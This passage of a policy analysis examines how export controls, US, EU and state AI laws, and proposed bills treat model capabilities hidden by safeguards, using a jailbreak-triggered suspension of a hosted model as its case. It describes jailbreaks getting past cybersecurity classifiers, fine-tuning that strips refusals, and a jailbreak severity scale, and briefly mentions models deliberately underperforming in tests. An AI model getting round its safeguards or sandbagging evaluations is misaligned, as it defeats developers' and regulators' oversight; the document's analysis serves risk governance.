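On July 30, the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested that it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The person must have known that they were using the item remotely, or been negligent in not knowing. The bill's sponsors were thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, but the text lets BIS choose which items to cover, and BIS could choose AI models.

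If the bill passed, BIS could regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Two questions about Fable 5 would remain unresolved, namely whether a model is such an item and how a provision about military intelligence in a few countries can cover every foreigner.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips in data centres, not models, so the June letters remain the clearest precedent for applying export controls to a hosted model.

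### Defenders and critics

The case for the government is that if officials think a jailbreak may give foreigners a hacking capability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and examine the technical merits later. A Commerce spokesman defended the outcome on similar grounds, citing how quickly the department had resolved its concerns. Writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless adds that the controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they exist for.

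This argument would be very strong if Anthropic had been about to publish the weights, because nobody could have recalled them, but it is weaker for a hosted product. Each day of delay would have exposed one more day of answers, while Anthropic monitored the traffic, kept 30 days of records and worked on a fix. Acting first still makes sense if a single day could be disastrous, but on the public evidence, this jailbreak did not come close to that.

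Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter headed "Free Fable". They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the Commerce Department had not restricted comparable products, including OpenAI's Daybreak. They also complained that the shutdown took a tool away from defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were already so sensitive that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

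The signatories' claim that these models are not unique is better supported for the Amazon report, where the weaker models matched Fable 5, than for the full ability of the underlying model. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

Other critics objected mainly to the process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, accepted that export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a process set out in statute. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an article in Just Security, suggests that Commerce could have ended much of the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what steps would remove it.

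Some of that speculation was that the export controls were revenge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in another case, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither decision concerned the Commerce letter. Hostility elsewhere in the government makes a political motive easier to believe, but Amazon's warning gave Commerce a separate reason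 to act.

The shutdown also affected governments that had no part in the dispute. Axios reports that allies lost tools they were using for cyber defence, and Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at their dependence on decisions in Washington. R Street argues that the order gave other countries a reason to build their own models. Export controls are meant to keep a capability from adversaries, and they work less well if they also encourage allies to buy elsewhere.

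### How an end-use control became a product ban

Section 744.22 concerns how military intelligence services in certain countries might use an item. Its application to Claude Fable 5, a general assistant, caused every user to lose access on June 12. Three features of the product and the letter led to this result.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model, so evidence about Fable 5's safeguards raised concern about Mythos 5's abilities. The licence requirement depended on users' nationality, although the danger came from what they asked the model to do. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, the ban on foreigners blocked everyone's access. The restrictions did not require a finding that any customer was misusing Fable 5.

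In the terms of older export rules, Commerce mixed two tests. It let Anthropic launch Fable 5 even though the underlying model's hacking ability was already known, intervened only after someone got past a safeguard, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved that safeguard. In these decisions, the department judged the product by how hard the ability was to unlock, much as BIS does with switched-off encryption. But the scope of the June 12 letter would have suited a product whose full ability was open to anyone. Lutnick also didn't specify how hard unlocking the ability had to be.

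No current product can pass a standard that forbids every successful jailbreak, as Anthropic objected on the day of the letter. The UK AI Security Institute has a record of finding universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious than the one in the Amazon report, and this supports the objection. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that requiring perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models at all.

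Legion's experience shows that a control on a base model can also affect narrow apps built on it. Its drafting tool, the equivalent of product B, runs on a rented model. Nobody accused Legion or its lawyers of anything, and the company could neither test the jailbreak nor repair the classifier. The ban would not have affected a maker of product C, which ships an open-weight model on the device, even though that model's safeguards are much easier to remove.

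A narrower order might have been possible. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send almost all computer security questions to the weaker model until the new classifier was ready, as Anthropic had done with biology questions at launch. That would have annoyed programmers, because a classifier can't easily separate security work from ordinary coding. A clever jailbreak might also still have gotten past the classifier. But most of people's ordinary work with Fable 5 could probably have continued.

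## Do AI laws count capabilities that safeguards hide?

Most AI laws cover a powerful model whether or not it has safeguards, because their definitions depend on the computing used to train the model or on what the model could do. Safeguards matter later, when someone has to decide whether the developer has reduced the risk enough. But makers of fine-tuned products usually escape the rules on dangerous capabilities, because those rules apply to the company that trained the base model. The rules also have a threshold for anyone who modifies the model, but it is far above what it takes to remove a refusal.

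### The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 came closest to defining a regulated model by its latent capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still publishes the definition in its glossary, under *dual-use foundation model*. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. It must also perform very well, or be a model that "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

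A model meets the definition even if its developer gives users a version with safeguards against the unsafe capabilities. The definition therefore covers abilities like the hacking skill that Fable 5's classifiers block. The words "easily modified" extend the definition to abilities that a short training run could bring out.

A large model fine-tuned on recipes would probably have met the definition too, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of a model's other abilities in place. Its maker might still have argued that it no longer had a wide range of uses. But because of the size requirement, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, fell outside the definition however dangerous it was.

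The definition didn't specify who must find a model easy to modify. A leading developer such as Z.ai could greatly improve the hacking skill of GLM-5.2's base model, but a criminal group might not be able to. An official could therefore consider GLM-5.2 easy or hard to modify, depending on which attacker they had in mind.

In practice, officials relied on a simpler test. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the order contained two complementary definitions. The second was a temporary threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of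 their safety tests. Because the order required these reports but did not limit sales, a broad definition was easier to accept.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department finished a permanent reporting rule. The definition still appears in a NIST guide to secure software development, but it no longer imposes a duty on anyone.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

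A week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the US export control list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations.

This control applied in the same way whether or not a model had safeguards, which is reasonable for a rule about weights. But it did not address jailbreaks of hosted products, because users of those products never receive the weights.

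According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The second exemption meant that fewer existing closed models would be controlled as open-weight models improved. If open-weight models were about six months behind, as Epoch AI found for hacking in October 2026, a leading closed model might have stayed subject to the control for only about that long. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could also export controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

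Under these terms, a fine-tuned copy of a controlled closed model would have remained controlled, because further training adds to the operations already performed. A company that put such a model inside a cooking app on a phone would have exported controlled weights with every foreign sale. An open-weight model that a company fine-tuned on recipes and kept private would generally not have been controlled, because recipes wouldn't make it more powerful than the best open-weight models.

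The comparison with open-weight models may also have left a gap. If officials judged power by general performance, a closed model specially trained in hacking could have been exempt even if it was better at hacking than any model an attacker could download.

Accounts differ on whether the government repealed this control or only stopped enforcing it, partly because Commerce published two versions of the same press release in May 2025. Commerce said on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Despite its title, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Akin, explains that the head of BIS had told officials not to enforce the rule.

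BIS planned to rescind parts of the 2025 rule, and in February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew the new rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the press release. In its decision of May 12, 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, so the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the blanket non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to pursue violations and that a promise not to enforce a rule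 might not fully protect them.

BIS repealed the entry for model weights in its November 2026 rule on data centres, after the control had gone unenforced for about 18 months. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, this list-based control on advanced model weights had not yet been repealed.

### Models and systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the products that contain them. The Act calls a base model a "general-purpose AI model" if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and developers can build it into many products. An "AI system" is roughly the finished product, such as a chatbot or an app.

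The Act's duties on models depend on capability. The developer of any general-purpose model must document it and give information to the companies that build on it. Much heavier duties apply if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork but not from these heavier duties.

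The duties on systems depend mainly on intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The strictest ordinary rules apply to a list of high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Cooking is not on the list, so the maker of a cooking app mainly has to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

A tutoring app can be on the list, and so count as high-risk, if a school uses it to evaluate what pupils have learned. Its maker then has to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. This category exists because a faulty system could damage a child's education. The cooking app and the tutoring app might run on the same model and be equally able to help with an attack, but the EU would regulate the tutoring app more strictly for reasons unrelated to that ability.

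The maker of a high-risk system must also consider foreseeable misuse, which might include pupils trying to jailbreak the tutor. The maker of the cooking app has no similar duty under these rules.

This division works fairly well for product B, the app on a rented model. The base model's developer tests for dangerous capabilities once, and thousands of small companies can build on the result. The division works less well if an app's maker fine-tunes the model, because that can weaken the safeguards the developer tested.

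### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act left unclear how much someone could change a general-purpose model before becoming responsible for it as a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed that a downstream developer become the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a recipe company fine-tunes it with 10²⁰. The threshold and the company's distance from it are:

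$$\frac{6\times10^{25}}{3}=2\times10^{25} \qquad\qquad \frac{2\times10^{25}}{10^{20}}=200{,}000$$

The company would have to do 200,000 times as much training before it became a provider. If it can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the guidelines use one third of the Act's threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still 33,000 times what the company used.

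Even 10²⁰ is a generous figure for a recipe app. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, as in the example. The table applies the same formula to different amounts of fine-tuning, assuming that each training example has 500 tokens and that the company trains on the data once.

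| Fine-tuning of the example model | Tokens | Operations | How far below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 50,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 170 million times |
| 5,000 recipes | 2.5 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | About 3.3 million times |
| The 10²⁰ example | About 42 million | 10²⁰ | 200,000 times |
| Enough to reach the threshold | About 8.3 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | At the threshold |

The first row matters because Guo and colleagues broke the refusals of a much smaller Llama model with 100 harmless examples. Nobody has shown that so few would do the same to a model of this size. Even if it took 100,000, the modifier would remain far below the threshold.

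Compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards because it reflects the amount of training, not its effect. A short training run can remove or restore a safeguard without registering under the EU test. Some changes, such as switching off a classifier, use no training compute.

Compute is more informative about new skills, because teaching a model a difficult subject usually takes more data and training than changing how it behaves. A modifier who used a third of the original compute could well have created a model with new dangers. But the threshold may still be too high. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models that resisted relearning dangerous biology for about 300 million tokens of training. Training the example model on that much text would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, and the threshold is almost 28,000 times that.

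The Commission chose a compute threshold for practical reasons. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, and a high threshold spares small firms from duties designed for the largest developers. The guidelines describe the test as indicative, so the Commission can revise it as evidence accumulates. Anyone whose modification crosses the threshold is mainly responsible for that modification, but also takes on the systemic-risk duties if they applied to the original model.

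### What EU testers have to look for

The EU's strongest requirement to assess capabilities that safeguards hide is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

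The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires evaluators to use the best available elicitation methods so that they don't underestimate a model's capabilities. These methods can include fine-tuning, careful prompting, extra computing while the model runs, and tools that a real user would connect to it. Evaluators must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly in tests.

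At a minimum, evaluators' elicitation has to match what the relevant attackers could do. For an open-weight model, this standard should rule out tests that leave the refusals in place. For a hosted model, evaluators can reasonably concentrate on prompting, unless the scenario includes attackers who steal the weights or use the provider's fine-tuning service.

The code has separate rules for safeguards, which have to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Independent evaluators should also get suitable access to the model, including a version with few or no safeguards if one exists. A developer who followed these rules would know both what the base model can do and how well the product's safeguards hide it.

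OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss nearly met this standard, although the company published the work for its own purposes. But a recipe company below the one-third threshold has no duty under the code to test its fine-tuned version.

### California and New York

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, tried to cover derived models. The version the legislature passed in 2024 treated a fine-tuned copy of a large model as a "derivative" of the original unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that released open weights would therefore have been partly responsible for what others did to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models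 could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

California's current law, SB 53, places less responsibility on developers. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The legislature excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. It also dropped a power that would have let the attorney general adjust one of the definitions, so California cannot use that power to add a small model that turns out to be unusually dangerous.

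The law still covers a model that has safeguards. A large developer has to explain how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. These are separate steps, so a developer can't properly skip the assessment just because a classifier would block the dangerous answers. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and decides how hard to look for hidden capabilities, and the law has no elicitation standard like the EU code's.

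SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuned models. It counts the compute for the original training and for any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. On a literal reading, a recipe company that fine-tunes a model above the threshold has produced another model above the threshold, and so becomes a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a transparency report, though not a full safety framework. On a narrower reading, only the compute that the recipe company itself used counts towards its total. This reading is more plausible, since the wording was probably meant to stop a large developer from dividing one training effort into smaller stages.

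New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now resembles California's law after amendments agreed with the governor. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered smaller models made by distillation. It counted a distilled model as a frontier model if training it cost more than $5 million, even if it used less compute than the usual threshold. This was one of the few attempts to track a capability from one model to another rather than only count the operations used in training.

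The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, which would exclude most small makers of fine-tuned apps under either reading of the compute rule. Unlike the state laws, it doesn't require the deaths or damage in a catastrophic risk to come from a single incident. This would help it cover latent hacking skills, which might cause a billion dollars of damage through many small attacks.

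CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to create and publish safety frameworks. This approach produces useful evidence about base models but does little about a cooking app whose fine-tuning has weakened the base model's refusals, because the app's maker usually has no framework to publish. Much of the laws' effect will also depend on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

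### The June 2026 executive order

The executive order of June 2, 2026 made capability the federal test again, but it covers a narrower subject than the 2023 definition and imposes no compulsory duties. HSF Kramer explains that the government may review a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials are to use benchmarks focused on hacking to identify "covered frontier models". As of the end of June, the government had not published the definitions or procedures.

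The effect on safeguarded products depends on how officials run the benchmarks. If they test a model through the ordinary product, strong classifiers could keep a very capable model below the threshold. Tests without those classifiers would measure the model's underlying ability, but not whether the product was safe to release. Commerce's order against Fable 5 ten days later followed a reported jailbreak, which suggests that officials cared about both the model's ability and the product's safety.

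The order's voluntary reviews are for developers of advanced models. A company that fine-tunes one of these models for recipes has no obvious role in the reviews, although it could lose access to the model if officials persuade the developer to delay or withdraw it.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were pending in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

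The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers modifications in the most detail. Like SB 53, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning towards the total. But it also defines a "substantial modification" by changes to the model's release, which need not use any training compute. Examples include publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, or adding a feature, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

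This definition fits the evidence on latent capabilities much better than the EU's one-third test, because it covers changes that can weaken safeguards without new training by the developer. Under the July text, the developer would have to decide whether such a change required a new public disclosure. The bill would give the regulator 180 days to write criteria for these decisions.

The duties would still fall on the largest companies. A developer counts as "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A "very large" one has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and an independent organisation would assess whether it had reduced its risks enough. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), who co-leads the July bill, notes that developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the lower tiers. A recipe company would not meet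 the spending requirement even if its fine-tuned model counted as a frontier model.

The July text also has an unusual rule that a model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if someone could find substantially similar information in a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a free open-weight model would have given the same one. The January 2025 export control did nearly the opposite by exempting closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight ones. The bill is less clear about assistance. It counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a downloadable model arguably makes such help publicly available.

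Under the July text, the regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare models that turned out to be harmless. But training methods keep getting more efficient, so a future model might develop dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Only Congress could then bring that model under the law.

Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without her original co-leader, Rep. Jay Obernolte. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

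Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, Targeted News Service reports. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing, as under FRONTIER. Its effect on latent capabilities would depend largely on whether fine-tuned versions needed their own approval. Requiring approval for every version could delay thousands of harmless apps, but if no version needed it, a developer might win approval because of refusals that its customers then weakened.

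The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and again before public release. Testing before internal use could be particularly useful for finding hidden abilities, because companies often try out a model internally before finishing the safeguards for the public version. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but emergency powers to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

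The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This provision fits the case of an AI agent that breaks into a company's network by mistake better than the case of a person who deliberately jailbreaks a cooking app. A state could add its own rules for derived models, since the bill's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

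### How the rules apply to three products

The table assumes that products A and B use a closed base model whose training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that C uses the open-weight model from the worked example, whose training took 6 × 10²⁵. Both models have dangerous abilities that safeguards hide. Small companies make B and C, and each company has lightly fine-tuned its model on recipes or lessons. The entries for bills assume that Congress passes them.

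| Rule | A: hosted assistant | B: app on a rented hosted model | C: app with open weights on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US definition (revoked January 2025) | Covered, despite its safeguards | Base model covered; the fine-tuned version probably covered too | Probably covered, if removing refusals counts as easy modification |
| January 2025 control on weights (unenforced from May 2025, abolished November 2026) | Weights covered, but customers never receive them | The same | Not covered; below 10²⁶ operations |
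| EU duties on models | Provider must test and reduce systemic risk | The base model's provider has these duties; the app's maker does not | The base model's developer has these duties; the app's maker does not |
| EU duties on systems | Light, unless sold for a high-risk purpose | Light for cooking; heavier for a tutor that evaluates pupils | The same as B |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Covered, despite its safeguards | The base model's developer is covered; the app's maker probably is not | Not covered; below 10²⁶ operations |
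| June 2026 executive order | Provider may volunteer for review | The base model's provider may volunteer; the app's maker has no clear role | The base model's developer may volunteer; the app's maker has no clear role |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Covered; a new fine-tuning service could require a new risk assessment | The base model's developer is covered; the app's maker is too small for the main duties | Not covered; below 10²⁶ operations |
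| MONITOR Act | Needs approval before release | Base model needs approval; the app is affected only if fine-tuned versions need it too | The same as B, if the base model counts as advanced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use and before release | Government tests the base model | Government tests the base model, if it counts as a frontier model and its developer is within US reach |

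## What should trigger regulation, and who should carry the duties?

Lawmakers mostly identify powerful AI models by training compute because companies can count it. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and people disagree about how to measure danger directly. A regulator could ask what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards, how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, what people actually use it for, or how much it costs to bring out a hidden ability. These tests give different results for a cooking app built on a powerful model, and they depend on information that different companies hold.

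### Worst-case capability

A worst-case test measures what a model can do without safeguards, after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss before releasing it, and the EU's code of practice calls for something close to it for the most powerful models. The main argument for the test is that abilities last longer than safeguards. A provider can loosen a classifier in a day and a customer can fine-tune away the model's refusals, but its knowledge of chemistry stays in the weights.

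Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, would place a duty of this kind on the companies that build base models. These companies would have to explore a model's harmful capabilities thoroughly and work out which later modifications could make the risk unacceptable. Testing the model only as its developer trained it would miss a lot. The paper cites research on later improvements, such as giving a model tools or better prompts, most of which raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

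Worst-case testing matters most when a developer can't take the model back. An organiser of a large biology trial argues in a post for METR (2026), which tests AI models, that some uncertainty about a hosted model may be tolerable for a few months because its provider can tighten the safeguards if later evidence is bad. That reasoning fails for published weights, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

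By contrast, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm depends on the users, software and institutions around a model, so testing the model alone can wrongly predict where harm will arise. A worst-case test also can't distinguish between products built on the same model. It is therefore a good way to choose which base models need attention, but it helps little in deciding what a recipe company should do.

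### Added harm

An added-harm test counts only what a model lets people do that they couldn't do with other available tools, which researchers call marginal risk. The case for it is that blocking help attackers can get elsewhere burdens ordinary users without protecting anyone. For example, while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, attackers could still have got the help described in the Amazon report from weaker models.

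Many AI companies hold some version of this view. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let it lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

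In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that puts added harm into numbers. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates ways of getting past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores zero | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond those tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
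| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The user does nearly all the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

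The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain goes straight to CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise the total sets the minimum level, and the assessor can assign a higher one, for example if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

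Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when supposedly no other tool could, would count as serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This makes sense for a flaw that defenders know about and can fix. It would make less sense in biology, which the scale doesn't cover. If five freely available models could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a sixth would add little, but all six would still be dangerous.

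Anthropic also has an interest in how such a scale works. It published the draft soon after its dispute with the Commerce Department, and the bypass at the centre of that dispute might well score CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same tasks. That rating could be correct, but a regulator who adopted the scale would still want someone other than the developer to choose the comparison tools. The regulator would also have to adapt the scale, because it rates jailbreaks rather than whole products.

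### The choice of baseline

The baseline for comparison can shift over time even when everyone is honest. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers don't consistently state which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk grows.

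Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 10% over the models already on the market. After ten such releases, the risk could have grown by a factor of:

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

No developer would have broken the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline avoids it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to setting one because it does not count other AI models as public sources of information.

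Percentages can mislead too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A threshold should therefore state the added risk in absolute terms.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note that comparing a model with a competitor's is also difficult because a company would need to know how capable the rival model is and how well its safeguards work, which rivals often keep private. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company getting permission to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. This analogy fits accidents better than deliberate attacks, because passengers benefit from a careful airline whatever its rivals do, but an attacker can choose the least protected model.

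### What a laboratory trial can measure

The most direct way to measure added harm is an uplift study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one run in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

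The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers commonly use as a tool. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

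The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants may not have used the models well, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for advice. The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

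Bad advice may explain part of the result. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right pieces of DNA and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

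Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Models still can't plan such work reliably. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether they can design complete DNA-assembly experiments, GPT-6 Astra did best but passed only 27% of the protocol-development tasks. The 2025 trial probably understates how much current models could help a novice, but we don't know by how much.

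Estimates also vary with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. Only 57 people took part, and solving problems on a computer is easier than making an experiment work.

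Even a reliable uplift figure would not directly measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Trials are also slow. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR recommends running trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests, since few developers could wait for a separate trial before each release.

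### Actual use

A use-based rule regulates what people do with a model and largely leaves out what else the model could do. Wang and colleagues argue for this approach because one general model can write children's stories, screen job applicants and debug software, and each use has its own dangers and often its own laws. These uses share only technical features, such as model size and training compute, which are poor predictors of any particular harm.

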